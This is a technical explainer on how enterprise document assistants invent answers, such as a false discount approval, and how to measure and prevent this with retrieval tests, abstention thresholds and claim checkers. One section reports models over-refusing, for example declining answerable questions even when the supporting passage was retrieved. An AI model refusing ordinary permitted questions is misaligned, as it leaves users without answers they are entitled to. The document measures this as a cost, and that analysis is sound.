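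The tests also count different things. A RIKER question asks for one fact, so an answer about a person who doesn't exist must be invented. Miao and colleagues' questions are often broader, and a model could fail by summarising the available passages accurately without mentioning what is missing. A 57% failure rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean 57% of answers contained an invented fact.

### Absent records and retrieval misses

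In most of these tests, the requested information does not exist. The simulated team in HERB never discussed its competitors, and the RIKER lease never had a pet clause. In the discount example, the approval exists but the search misses it.

To estimate how often users would see an invented answer, a company needs to measure both situations. Let a be the share of questions with no record in the collection, and m the share of the remaining questions for which the search misses the necessary passage. If the model invents an answer to a share f of questions after a retrieval miss and a share g when the record is absent, the overall rate is

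(1 − a) · m · f + a · g

This leaves out mistakes the model makes after receiving the right passage. Suppose that 10% of questions have no record, that the search misses the record for 31.6% of the others (matching keyword search's average recall of 68.4% in EnterpriseRAG-Bench), and that f and g, the rates at which the model invents an answer in these two cases, are both 20%. The model would then invent answers to 5.7% of all questions because the search missed the record, and to 2.0% because no record exists. In this example, about three-quarters of the invented answers come from search misses, which the tests mostly leave out.

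We also can't assume that f and g are equal. A real approval leaves traces in other documents, such as a request, a revised price or a later message that begins "Now that the discount is approved". If the search returns these traces but misses the approval itself, the model has good evidence that somebody approved the discount but no evidence of who did. That could make it more likely to guess a name than if nobody had discussed a discount. An agent might instead use the traces to find the missing message.

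Existing tests contain many retrieval misses, but their published results don't separate invented answers from abstentions. In EnterpriseRAG-Bench, embedding search missed the one necessary document for 90 of the 175 basic questions, and GPT-5.4 failed to answer 87 correctly. Some of those 87 replies may have been abstentions and others false claims. Sun and colleagues released the documents, questions and scoring code, so another team could rerun the test and count each kind.

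In HERB, GPT-4o similarly scored 23 out of 100 on questions about people when it had to search as an agent, compared with 53 when given exactly the right evidence. The search therefore accounts for much of the shortfall, but the scores don't show how often the model named the wrong person rather than nobody.

### Removing a known approval

A company can measure what happens after a retrieval miss by removing the evidence for an approval it knows about and asking the question again. For the discount, the test would work like this:

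1. Choose an approval from a reliable source, such as the finance department's approval log, and confirm that the chat thread records it too.
2. Ask the assistant who approved the discount. Keep the question only if it names the finance director and the retrieved passages support the answer.
3. In a test copy of the index, remove the reply and every other passage that shows who approved the discount, including forwarded emails and meeting minutes. Leave the request, the draft contract and the organisation chart.
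4. Ask the same question again, with the same settings and the same number of retrieved passages.
5. Compare the new answer with the passages that the model received.

The possible answers need separate categories, because they lead to different problems.

| Answer after the removal | Result |
|---|---|
| "I found no record of an approval" | Correct abstention |
| "The sales vice-president approved it" | False approval |
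| "The finance director approved it" | True but unsupported |
| "Nobody approved it" | False and unsupported |

Chandradevan and colleagues used this design with public facts from Wikipedia. They kept a question only if the search could find its evidence in the complete index and none of the top 50 results contained the answer after they removed the source articles. They then asked each question with the complete index and with an index that lacked the source articles (about 30 passages) and any other passage containing the answer. The search still returned its usual number of results, so the length of the list didn't reveal the removal.

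Testing the models with and without the evidence in the index shows how much they relied on memory. On Natural Questions, Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly 54.1% of the time with the evidence and 41.6% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 31.5% and 4.3%. The newest models in this test are therefore the hardest to assess with public facts. Asking about a private approval instead avoids most of this problem.

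*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) reports a similar test with 400 questions from each of three datasets. After the evidence was removed, a standard agent correctly declined to answer 76.7% of the time and gave a false, unsupported answer 12.8% of the time. A version that searched for explicit combinations of words declined 82.8% of the time and gave such answers 8.3% of the time. The paper's explanation is that repeated failures of an exact search are a clearer sign of missing evidence than a list of loosely related passages. The test counts correct answers given without evidence separately, and a company's own test should too.

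A company can't copy the Wikipedia procedure exactly. Removing every passage that contains the finance director's name would also remove the organisation chart and many ordinary messages. Those documents might lead the model to a wrong name, so removing them would make the test too easy. Someone has to check which passages show who approved the discount and remove only those. If a message saying "finance signed this off" stays in the index, it supports an answer that names the department but not one that names the director.

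The company should also include some requests that managers rejected or never answered. It can use these to measure the absent-record rate, g, on the same kind of documents and compare it directly with the rate after a removal. It should also report how many approvals the assistant identified correctly before the removal, because otherwise an assistant that always abstains would get a perfect score.

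Removing the approval from the index is a harsher test for an agent than an ordinary retrieval miss, because the agent could recover from an ordinary miss by searching again. A company can test for that recovery by hiding the approval from the first search only, then checking whether the agent keeps looking or names someone from the documents it already has.

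## Safeguards before an answer is written

A company can prevent some invented approvals before the model writes anything. The assistant can look up the answer in a database instead of searching free text, check whether a search has found enough information, and decline to answer when the evidence is weak. Each safeguard usually slows the assistant down or makes it decline some questions it could have answered correctly.

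### Sending approval questions to the approval log

Many companies keep approvals and signed contracts in a system of record. When the salesperson asks who approved the 12% discount, the assistant can recognise an approval question, identify the customer and discount, and look up the entry in the approval log. The log has a field for the approver, so the model doesn't have to infer a name from a draft contract and an organisation chart.

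A router is a component that chooses where to send a question. In *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) built one from two sets of example questions, those that need a document search and those that don't. The router compares the embedding of each new question with both sets. They tested it against an agent that decided whether to search, using a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missed and unnecessary searches. The router scored about 96 on finance questions and 97 on English grammar questions, and the agent scored about 99 and 100. On general factual claims, the router scored 88 and the agent 65, because the agent failed to search for about half of the claims that needed it.

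Recognising an approval question is harder than choosing whether to search. "Can I tell the customer it's a yes?" is about an approval but doesn't contain the word. A router that misses this will send the question to the ordinary search, where the model may guess. The agent's poor result on general claims suggests that a company should give the router explicit examples, including casual ones like this.

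The log can also miss approvals given elsewhere. The finance director approved the discount in a chat thread, so the log may have no entry for it. The assistant should therefore search the documents as well, then report both results: the log has no entry, but the finance director wrote "fine by me, until June" in the thread. Company rules determine whether that message counts as an approval. If the director agreed by telephone, neither search will find it. A company can reduce both problems by requiring people to enter chat and telephone approvals in the log before anyone acts on them.

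An existing entry may also be incomplete. In Gruenbaum and colleagues' simulated company, the contract record showed a service credit of 0 even though a salesperson had promised a credit on a call.

### Checking whether the search found enough

If the question goes to the document search, the assistant can check whether the passages contain enough evidence before it answers. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, show why it helps to check before an answer is generated. They used questions about fabricated news, which, like private approvals, no model could have learned about in training. Four methods that judged the evidence by reading a generated answer ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones only 50.3% to 52.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

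A good check also identifies what is missing. If it reports that the passages contain a discount request but no reply, the assistant can open the thread containing the request. Without that information, the assistant might reword the original question and get the same documents again.

### Searching again

Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agent-led search, describe it as a loop. At step t, the model has a working memory M_t, which starts with the user's question. It chooses whether to search, reason, use another tool or stop. If it searches and gets the result o_t, the memory becomes

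M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ {o_t}

The loop ends when the model stops it or reaches a step limit, and the model then answers from its memory. The loop lets the model recover from a retrieval miss, but mistakes stay in the memory too. If the model wrongly infers early on that the sales vice-president handles discounts, its later searches may all be about the vice-president.

The gains can be large. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about long company filings, Suresh and colleagues' system answered 92% correctly with GPT-5-mini, compared with 24% for traditional RAG. Given the right pages directly, GPT-5-mini answered 94% correctly, so having to search for them reduced accuracy only slightly. On another test, the system ranked 49.6% of the needed documents first, compared with 8.4% for a single search with the same search engine. The best embedding model, at 27.8%, is a fairer comparison because that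 search engine gives up some quality for speed and scale.

The agent used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search on that test and 7.8 times as many on FinanceBench. The improvement is also smaller when the ordinary search is already good. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro answered 82.2% of questions about document collections correctly as an agent and 78.6% with Google's managed search. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with fewer limits on how it explored the documents, read over 270 million tokens at a cost of $850, but was less accurate than the same model with a simple keyword search tool.

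Agents don't always use their extra searches well. In a study by Ferrazzi and colleagues, the agent searched again for only 10% of questions, and on average 53% of the documents it then received were ones it already had. Reranking the results of a single search gave a better list of documents.

More searching can also make a model less likely to abstain. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 public questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, the models correctly answered 68.8% of the answerable questions, up from 55.5%, but correctly abstained on 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. When the researchers let o4-mini search more, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while its abstention rate kept falling.

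In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) isolated the effect of the extra search rounds. They gave 27 models an old copy of a wiki about the game Minecraft and asked 700 questions answerable from it and 300 about features added later. After one search, the models correctly abstained on 56.4% of the unanswerable questions. When they could search up to twice more, that fell to 46.4%, and accuracy on the answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). The amount of text may be part of the cause, because retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also reduced abstention.

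One test question was about the Sulfur Cube, a creature missing from the old wiki. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B declined to answer. With further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same. A document assistant that keeps searching for a missing discount approval could similarly find another customer's approval and treat it as the right one.

Repeated search therefore helps with retrieval misses but can lead to more invented answers when no record exists. In the earlier example, 10% of questions had no record and the model invented answers to 7.7% of all questions. Suppose repeated search halves the misses but raises the invention rate when no record is found from 20% to 25%, roughly the proportional increase in Thakur and colleagues' test. The share of all questions with invented answers then falls to 6.1%. But if half of all questions have no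 record, that share rises from 13.2% to 14.5%.

For questions about approvals, an agent that reaches its step limit should abstain unless the passages it has gathered pass the sufficiency check.

### Deciding whether to answer

Even with the right passages, a model can misread them. Joren and colleagues developed a method called selective generation, which combines the sufficiency rating with the model's confidence:

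1. Estimate the model's confidence. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. For commercial models, where this would cost too much, they asked for the two most likely answers with a probability for each.
2. Rate the passages. A smaller model reads the retrieved text in blocks of 1,600 tokens and rates it sufficient if any one block is.
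3. Combine the two. With confidence c and a sufficiency rating s of 1 or 0, logistic regression estimates the probability that the answer is right as p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁c + w₂s)). It learns the weights w from questions with known answers.
4. Answer if p is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise abstain.

For Gemini, GPT and Gemma, the method raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%. The gain over using confidence alone was more than 10% for Gemma on one dataset at the strictest thresholds, and zero on another. Rating each block separately could cause trouble with approvals, because a discount request may be in one block and the reply "fine by me" in the next.

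A higher threshold reduces coverage, the share of questions the assistant answers. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) measured this trade-off on public questions with deliberately misleading evidence, using a model trained to judge how risky the evidence was. The table converts its percentages into counts per 1,000 questions.

| Coverage | Right answers | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
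| 100% | 526 | 474 | 0 |
| 80% | 496 | 304 | 200 |
| 50% | 390 | 110 | 500 |

The first 200 abstentions avoid 170 wrong answers and lose 30 right ones. The next 300 avoid 194 wrong answers but lose 106 right ones, so further abstentions lose more right answers for each wrong one avoided. The results also depend on a good score, since abstaining on the questions that a standard reranker scored lowest barely improved accuracy.

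Joren and colleagues let the model answer some questions despite insufficient passages, because it could often answer correctly from its training. That reason doesn't apply to a private approval, so a document assistant should require sufficient passages and use the confidence threshold as a second test. *SURE-RAG* (2026) also combines two tests, but it needs a candidate answer to check. It labels the answer as supported, refuted or lacking evidence, and gives it a separate score that is lowered for conflicts and gaps in the evidence. It releases the answer only if the label is "supported" and the score is high enough.

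The threshold for answering should depend on the harm an error would do. By the penalty rule described earlier, if a false approval does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. But a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to that probability. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) reports average confidence of 74% to 97% in tests of open models whose error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. The best general indicator was whether a model gave the same answer repeatedly. Even that could fail in the discount example, because a model may wrongly name the vice-president every time.

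### Statistical guarantees

A threshold that worked on past questions doesn't ensure a low error rate on new ones. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that traditional thresholds generally don't control the error rate among the answers a system gives. Recent methods choose the threshold so that they can state a limit on that rate.

In Kotte's version, a company first collects calibration questions with known answers. It chooses a target error rate α and a probability δ that the guarantee may fail. For each possible threshold, it counts the n questions the assistant would answer and the share R̂ that it would get wrong. A threshold passes if

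R̂ + √(log(2/δ) / 2n) ≤ α

The company first tests the strictest threshold that leaves enough answered questions for a test, then tries looser ones in order until one fails. It uses the last threshold that passed. The chance that the true error rate among answered questions exceeds α is then at most δ.

With δ at 10% and a target of 5%, a threshold needs at least 600 answered calibration questions, even if the assistant makes no mistakes on them. Tighter formulas need fewer questions, but small samples remain a problem for strict thresholds. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) bounds the estimation error for a fixed threshold. If only 50 test questions pass the threshold, the measured error rate could be off by about 17 percentage points in either direction, at 90% confidence.

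Kotte also calculates how often an assistant has to abstain to meet a target. Suppose it would get a share μ of all questions wrong if it always answered, and it actually answers a share p. To meet the target, at most αp of all questions can receive a wrong answer. Even if it would have got every declined question wrong, those account for at most 1 − p of the total. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives

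share of abstentions ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

An assistant with a 30% error rate must abstain on at least 26% of questions to cut the error rate among those it answers to 5%, and that minimum is possible only if it identifies its wrong answers perfectly. The three methods Kotte compared could certify only 51 to 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, mostly because the models' error rates were too high for the targets.

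The main assumption is that calibration questions and future questions are independent draws from the same population. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and applied the threshold to another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. This was a hard test, because the models would have got 40% to 84% of the new questions wrong without abstaining. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't solve the problem. A stricter monitor had no violations, but it also required the correct answers to the questions it declined. A company can't expect employees to supply those answers, and a reorganisation or a new product could change the questions they ask.

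A guarantee on the overall error rate can also allow many errors on one type of question. If 10% of the answers are about approvals, half of those can be wrong while the overall error rate is only 5%. To limit false approvals, a company has to calibrate separately on approval questions.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that methods in this field guarantee different things. Some produce a set of possible answers that usually includes the right one, but knowing that the approver is probably one of three people wouldn't help the salesperson much.

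### When a missing entry means "no"

"I found no record of an approval" can be true when "nobody approved it" is false, as the discount example showed. In database theory, the second kind of statement is justified under the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the database doesn't contain or imply as false. An airline can use this assumption for a passenger list, because anyone not on the list has no seat on the flight. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown. Search over a company's emails and chats should use the open-world assumption, because people also agree to things in conversations that nobody records.

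The closed-world assumption is safe only if the records are complete for the facts in question. A database can be complete for some facts but not others. For example, an approval log might include every discount above 10% since 2024 but few smaller ones. What the assistant can say therefore depends on which record it searched and how.

| Statement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "I found no approval in the sources I can search" | The assistant searched those sources |
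| "The approval log has no entry for this discount" | It looked up the right customer, discount and dates, and had access to every matching entry |
| "This discount does not have a valid approval" | The log is also up to date, and under company rules an approval is valid only once it is in the log |
| "Nobody agreed to this discount" | A complete record of everything that the people involved said |

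A search that returns the ten or twenty best passages can justify only the first statement, because the approval might be in the next passage, which the search didn't return. The third statement can be true even though the finance director agreed to the discount, because the rule determines what counts as an approval, not what the director wrote. Almost no company could justify the fourth statement.

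Models sometimes mistake missing evidence for evidence that something doesn't exist. One of Thakur and colleagues' questions asked how much protection copper horse armour gives. The old wiki didn't mention it because the game's developers added it later. Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points. After one search, 13.8% of all responses to unanswerable questions contained an unsupported denial like this. When the researchers switched on reasoning in 13 models, 315 correct abstentions became denials, while only 133 denials became abstentions. They hadn't told the models that the game might contain newer items, so an explicit warning might help. A company could also have its software insert a fixed sentence listing the sources it searched, instead of relying on the model's wording.

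A log can also contain direct evidence that nobody has approved a request, such as an entry marked "rejected" or "pending". Xie and colleagues found that models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when every relevant document indicated that a question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when every one seemed to support an answer. Just 13% to 22% of the documents the search returned for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Adding artificial documents that did so raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search ranked them too low. Looking up a request's status in the log avoids that ranking problem.

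### The cost of declining too often

If an assistant reports no record of an approval that is in the documents, the salesperson may withdraw a valid offer or ask the finance director to approve it again.

Instructions can increase abstention at a modest cost. Xie and colleagues compared three changes to the prompt, averaged over six models.

| Change to the prompt | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
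|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Say that abstaining is acceptable | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Show examples of good abstentions | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Ask the model to judge first whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |

If one question in ten is unanswerable, adding examples would lose about 16 right answers per 1,000 questions and gain about 13 correct abstentions. Adding them is worthwhile if an invented answer does noticeably more harm than a missing one, as it usually would when the question is about an approval.

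Stricter instructions can make models decline many more answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tried a prompt that allowed models to answer only from the supplied passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of unanswerable questions, but also 33% to 78% of answerable ones. Many of those refusals would be right for a document assistant, because each question came with a single passage, and it was the right one for only 46% of the answerable questions. The refusals of answerable questions therefore reflect the search as much as the prompt.

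But some models decline even when they have the evidence. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked which creature scares off cave spiders, it said that the context didn't contain the answer, although the top passage stated that cave spiders "are scared of armadillos".

Training a model to abstain can make this worse. Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to answer only from retrieved documents, correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The search had found the right passage for 91% of those, so missing evidence explains few of the refusals. The original model scored 43.2% on the questions Trust-Align declined.

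Training may also fail to increase abstention, as Joren and colleagues' experiment with Mistral showed. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B, using "I don't know" as the training answer only when the passages were insufficient. On one test set, the model's abstentions fell from 53.6% to 38.8% of questions after training, and its wrong answers rose from 26.8% to 36.2%.

Choosing a different model may work better than stricter prompts or extra training. In Thakur and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 31B, which had no special training to abstain, declined 83.3% of unanswerable questions after a single search and attempted 95.7% of answerable ones.

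## Checking a drafted answer against its sources

Even a model that usually abstains will sometimes draft a false approval. The assistant can catch it by comparing the draft with the retrieved passages before the employee sees it. This check tests only whether the passages support a claim, so it may reject a true statement that is missing from them or accept a false one that they contain.

### How a claim check works

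Most systems follow four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims, each stating one fact.
2. Find the evidence for each claim, either from the answer's citations or by searching the retrieved text again.
3. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Keep the supported claims, and remove or correct the others or block the whole answer.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system of this kind. Fixed rules split the answers, which averaged almost nine claims each, and a keyword method matches each claim to source text. A language model then reads the claim with the full source and judges whether the source supports it. The system converts the probabilities that the model gives to the words "Yes" and "No" into a score:

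P(support) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Claims that score at least 0.5 pass. The score is useful for ranking claims, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that sources support 80% of claims with that score.

### The five parts of an approval

An approval claim has at least five parts: a person, an act, an object, a date and a status, such as "final", "draft" or "valid until June". In the discount example, the assistant wrote that the sales vice-president approved the 12% discount on 3 March. A simple check would look for each part somewhere in the three retrieved documents.

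| Part | Drafted answer | Closest match in the documents | Match found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Sales vice-president | Organisation chart | Yes |
| Act | Approved | The request asks someone to approve | The word only |
| Object | 12% discount for this customer | Request and draft contract | Yes |
| Date | 3 March | Possibly the date of the draft contract | Possibly |
| Status | Final, with no end date | The contract is a draft | No |

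If a drafted answer says that the sales vice-president approved a 12% discount, the system has to check whether a document records that approval. Finding the vice-president's name in the organisation chart is not enough. When the system splits the answer into claims, it therefore has to keep the person, the approval and the discount together. If it checks "The company has a sales vice-president" and "Sales requested a 12% discount" separately, it will find support for both, even though no document records the approval.

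*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed to catch accidental matches. It scores each name, number or noun phrase on shared wording, similar meaning and matching numbers. Any phrase that appears exactly in the passage gets the maximum wording score, so the vice-president's title would get it from the organisation chart. The method then repeats the scoring after small changes, such as removing the strongest piece of evidence, and treats a large drop in the score as a warning.

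Removing the organisation chart would show that the vice-president's match is weak. But the same test could count against the correct answer, because only one chat message records the finance director's approval. Many real approvals appear in only one place, so a company shouldn't require a second source for each one.

Checking that an answer's numbers appear in the sources can mislead in the same way. When Leung and colleagues asked for a company's total liabilities, their system started with $150 million, subtracted an acquisition, a financing round and an investment, added a restructuring, and answered $85 million. The documents didn't contain enough information to work out a total, so the calculation would be invalid even if they contained each of those figures.

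Exact matching can also be too strict. In *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, Vukovic, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn the source text into a small database and query it to check an answer. A version that relied on exact matches between database entries had an F1 score of 39.7 out of 100, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty answers caught and the share of flags that are right. When the model could weigh the query results against the original text, the score rose to 71.3. An approval check that required exact matches would reject "finance director" if the message came from "@mkow", even if @mkow was the finance director.

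### Entailment models and language-model judges

An entailment model is usually a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Researchers often use these models to check citations, according to *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). The models can check many claims with little compute, but a claim about "the discount" may not make sense without the sentence before it.

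A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that reads the passages and the answer and flags any unsupported statements. It needs no special training and can explain its verdict. Developers can also train a smaller model for the task on answers in which people have marked the errors.

Many studies compare these methods on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,790 answers from six models from 2023. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, described restaurants and summarised news. Two people checked each answer and agreed 91.8% of the time on whether it contained an unsupported statement.

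RAGTruth's standard works well for checking claims about approvals because it counts any statement missing from the source as an error, even if the statement is true. For example, an answer can't name a local officer whom the source leaves unnamed. Turning an empty database field into a "no" is also an error. But RAGTruth's texts have little in common with office chat or contracts.

The table covers RAGTruth's 900 test answers to everyday questions. The two rows marked with an asterisk come from *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Vukovic and colleagues. The last column is an estimate that assumes roughly 18% of the answers were faulty, as Chen and colleagues' results imply.

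| Detector | Faulty answers caught | Flags that were right | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the whole answer | 97.5% | 30.1% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging claim by claim | 92.5% | 35.0% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a database of the source text | 92.5% | 42.8% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judging the whole answer* | 85.6% | 48.2% | 20% |
| LettuceDetect, a small trained model | 75.0% | 65.9% | 9% |
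| Mistral 7B, trained for the task* | 70.0% | 64.4% | 8% |
| RAG-HAT, a trained version of Llama 3 8B | 73.1% | 76.5% | 5% |

The general judges caught more faulty answers than the trained models but raised far more false alarms. Splitting the answer into claims helped Gemini somewhat, and the database helped more. However, the database method needs five prompts and more than five times as much input text as a single judgement. It also lost some of the source's information in 20% of the question-answering cases the researchers checked by hand.

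The three trained models learned from other RAGTruth answers, so they may do worse on a company's documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are several generations old, and current models would probably make better judges. Neither study tested an entailment model on its own against the source text.

Chen and colleagues tested a method that uses an entailment model to compare an answer with other answers to the same question. It caught over 90% of RAGTruth's faulty answers, but only about 21% of the answers it flagged were faulty. The method also relies on wrong answers differing from one another, but *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes how familiar associations in training text can produce confident, consistent errors that standard detectors miss. The association between sales vice-presidents and discounts may be one such association.

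### Longer documents and artificial errors

Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, also built a newer test called TRIVIA+. It has 3,224 answers from three models, with source texts of up to 94,000 characters. The best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used as a simple judge, reached an F1 of 69.4. It caught 82.1% of the faulty answers, and 60.1% of the answers it flagged were faulty. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 29% of the sound answers.

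Every detector did worse on long documents. Claude's F1 was 71 for texts under 1,000 characters and 62 for those over 5,000, while the score of a model trained for the task fell from 73 to 50. Twenty passages of a few hundred tokens each exceed 5,000 characters, so the lower figures are more relevant to a document assistant. Checking each claim against only a few passages would shorten the text, but it could leave out the message needed to understand "fine by me".

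A detector's score also depends on how the test errors were produced. The trained detector scored 99.6 on HaluEval, for which researchers told a model to write wrong answers. It scored only 66 to 67 on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, where the errors occurred naturally. A company that tests its checker on false approvals it asked a model to invent could therefore greatly overestimate how well the checker catches naturally occurring errors.

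Letting a language model label the test answers is just as risky. One version of the judge, with a few examples in its prompt, scored 92.9 on TRIVIA+ against labels from another language-model check but only 69.2 against human labels. Some of the apparent accuracy came from the two automatic checks making the same mistakes.

### Signals inside the model

Some detectors examine a model's internal calculations instead of asking it for a verdict. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, run a finished answer through a separate open model twice, once with the retrieved documents and once without them. For each token i of the answer, they calculate

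Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents)

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the token in the model's last layer. The documents should change this list more for a supported word than for an invented one. The method also accounts for information that reached the word through earlier parts of the answer. A trained classifier then scores each token, and a final step smooths the scores because errors usually span several words.

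CORTEX was better than the other internal methods at locating unsupported words in RAGTruth's answers to questions. Its average precision, which summarises the share of flags that are right across all thresholds, was 0.55 to 0.59, compared with 0.42 to 0.46 for the next best. It was about as good as its strongest rival at deciding whether an answer contained any error. CORTEX analyses answers with a separate open model, so it can check answers from closed models, but training it requires people to mark the unsupported words in many answers.

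The false approval could be hard to catch with this method. The organisation chart probably influenced the words "sales vice-president", so their representation might change a lot when the documents are added. Nobody has tested this. Showing that a document influenced the words is also weaker evidence than showing that it supports the claim.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace which earlier text contributed to each part of an answer. They found that unsupported parts tended to depend more on the model's own earlier words and less on the documents. Their method had F1 scores of 76.6 and 81.8 on two RAGTruth subsets, but these appear to measure how well it identifies sound answers, so they aren't comparable with the detector scores above.

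The method can also pass answers that contain suspicious parts, up to a chosen share. With a limit of 40%, it passed every sound answer from one of the models. It would also pass an answer with one false approval among five parts, so the limit for approvals should be zero.

Results on RAGTruth can also exaggerate how well internal methods work, because the models made far more errors when describing restaurants than in the other two tasks. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that flagged every restaurant description and nothing else. They measured its AUC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random faulty answer as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. The rule scored 0.71, almost as high as the 0.73 of ReDeEP, a leading internal method.

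Researchers trained or tuned five internal methods on RAGTruth and tested them on another set of questions, where their overall AUCs were between 0.48 and 0.55 (0.5 is chance level). CORTEX avoids the restaurant problem because its RAGTruth results cover only question answering. A company should still test any such detector on its own documents before relying on it.

### Removing, replacing or rewriting a claim

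Once a checker finds an unsupported claim, the system needs a way to repair it. In their August 2026 study, Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three repairs on 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. Removal deletes the claim. Extraction replaces it with the most similar piece of source text. Rewriting uses a language model to correct it. If the correction fails a second check, the system falls back on extraction and then removal. That check rejects names, dates and numbers missing from the source and tests again whether the source supports the claim.

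In one example, an answer claimed that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible prison term but not the arrest date. Removal deleted both facts, while extraction and rewriting kept the prison term.

Three language models then judged whether the answers still contained unsupported statements.

| Measure | Unchanged | Removal | Extraction | Rewriting |
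|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Answers judged faulty by Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Answers judged faulty by Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Answers judged faulty by Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Removal reduced the errors most but kept the fewest claims, and all three judges ranked the repairs in the same order. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because of the 176 answers in which human annotators had found no error, Qwen classified only 25.6% as sound, Llama 21.6% and Gemma 2.3%. Nobody measured whether readers found the repaired answers more useful.

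The repairs also changed 83.5% of the 176 answers that had nothing wrong with them, and removal cut their text by about a quarter on average. Among the claims that could be compared with human labels, the checker caught 86% of the unsupported ones but also flagged 27% of the others. If those false alarms were independent, an answer with nine sound claims would have about a 94% chance of at least one. The real figure was somewhat lower, partly because false alarms tend to cluster in the same answers.

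Changing the threshold wouldn't have solved this, because the share of flagged claims that were actually unsupported stayed between 33% and 46% at every threshold tested.

Removing the sentence that claims an approval may not be enough. If the draft continues "so you can offer the customer 12%", that advice depends on the deleted claim and has to go too. Extraction could replace the claim with a sentence from the discount request, which would be accurate but wouldn't answer the question. In one of the study's examples, extraction replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its menu.

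Rewriting the draft could produce a useful answer, such as "Sales requested the discount, but I found no record of an approval." It could also replace the vice-president with someone else named in the documents who isn't recorded as approving the discount either. A safer rule is to block the draft when the sources don't support its main claim about the approval, then search again or return a standard message declining to answer.

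### Citations and exact quotations

A citation lets the reader check a statement against a passage, but the model may not have taken the statement from that passage. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also influenced what the model wrote. For example, a model might know from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then look for a document that mentions Berlin. A citation to a page that names Berlin as the capital would be correct but not faithful, and a citation to one that only praises the city's nightlife would be neither.

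Researchers tested the citations of Command R+, a model trained to provide them. They added short phrases the model had cited, usually two to four tokens long, to other documents and asked the questions again. When the model repeated the statement, it cited a random document containing the added phrase 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for relevant documents it hadn't cited before and 55% for documents it had cited for something else.

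The study covered one model and didn't directly observe where the model's answers came from. A document with the added phrase also contains the cited words, so citing it isn't entirely wrong. Still, the results show how easily a matching phrase can get a relevant document cited. The vice-president's title in the organisation chart might have the same effect.

*Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval* (Takacs, Bracher and Vakulenko, 2026) reports a related pattern in SEAL, a search model that finds documents by generating phrases they might contain. SEAL ranked the right document first 75.0% of the time when those phrases included the answer, and 34.9% of the time when they didn't. The researchers concluded that SEAL was finding documents to fit information it had already learned, though the questions it could answer may also have been easier.

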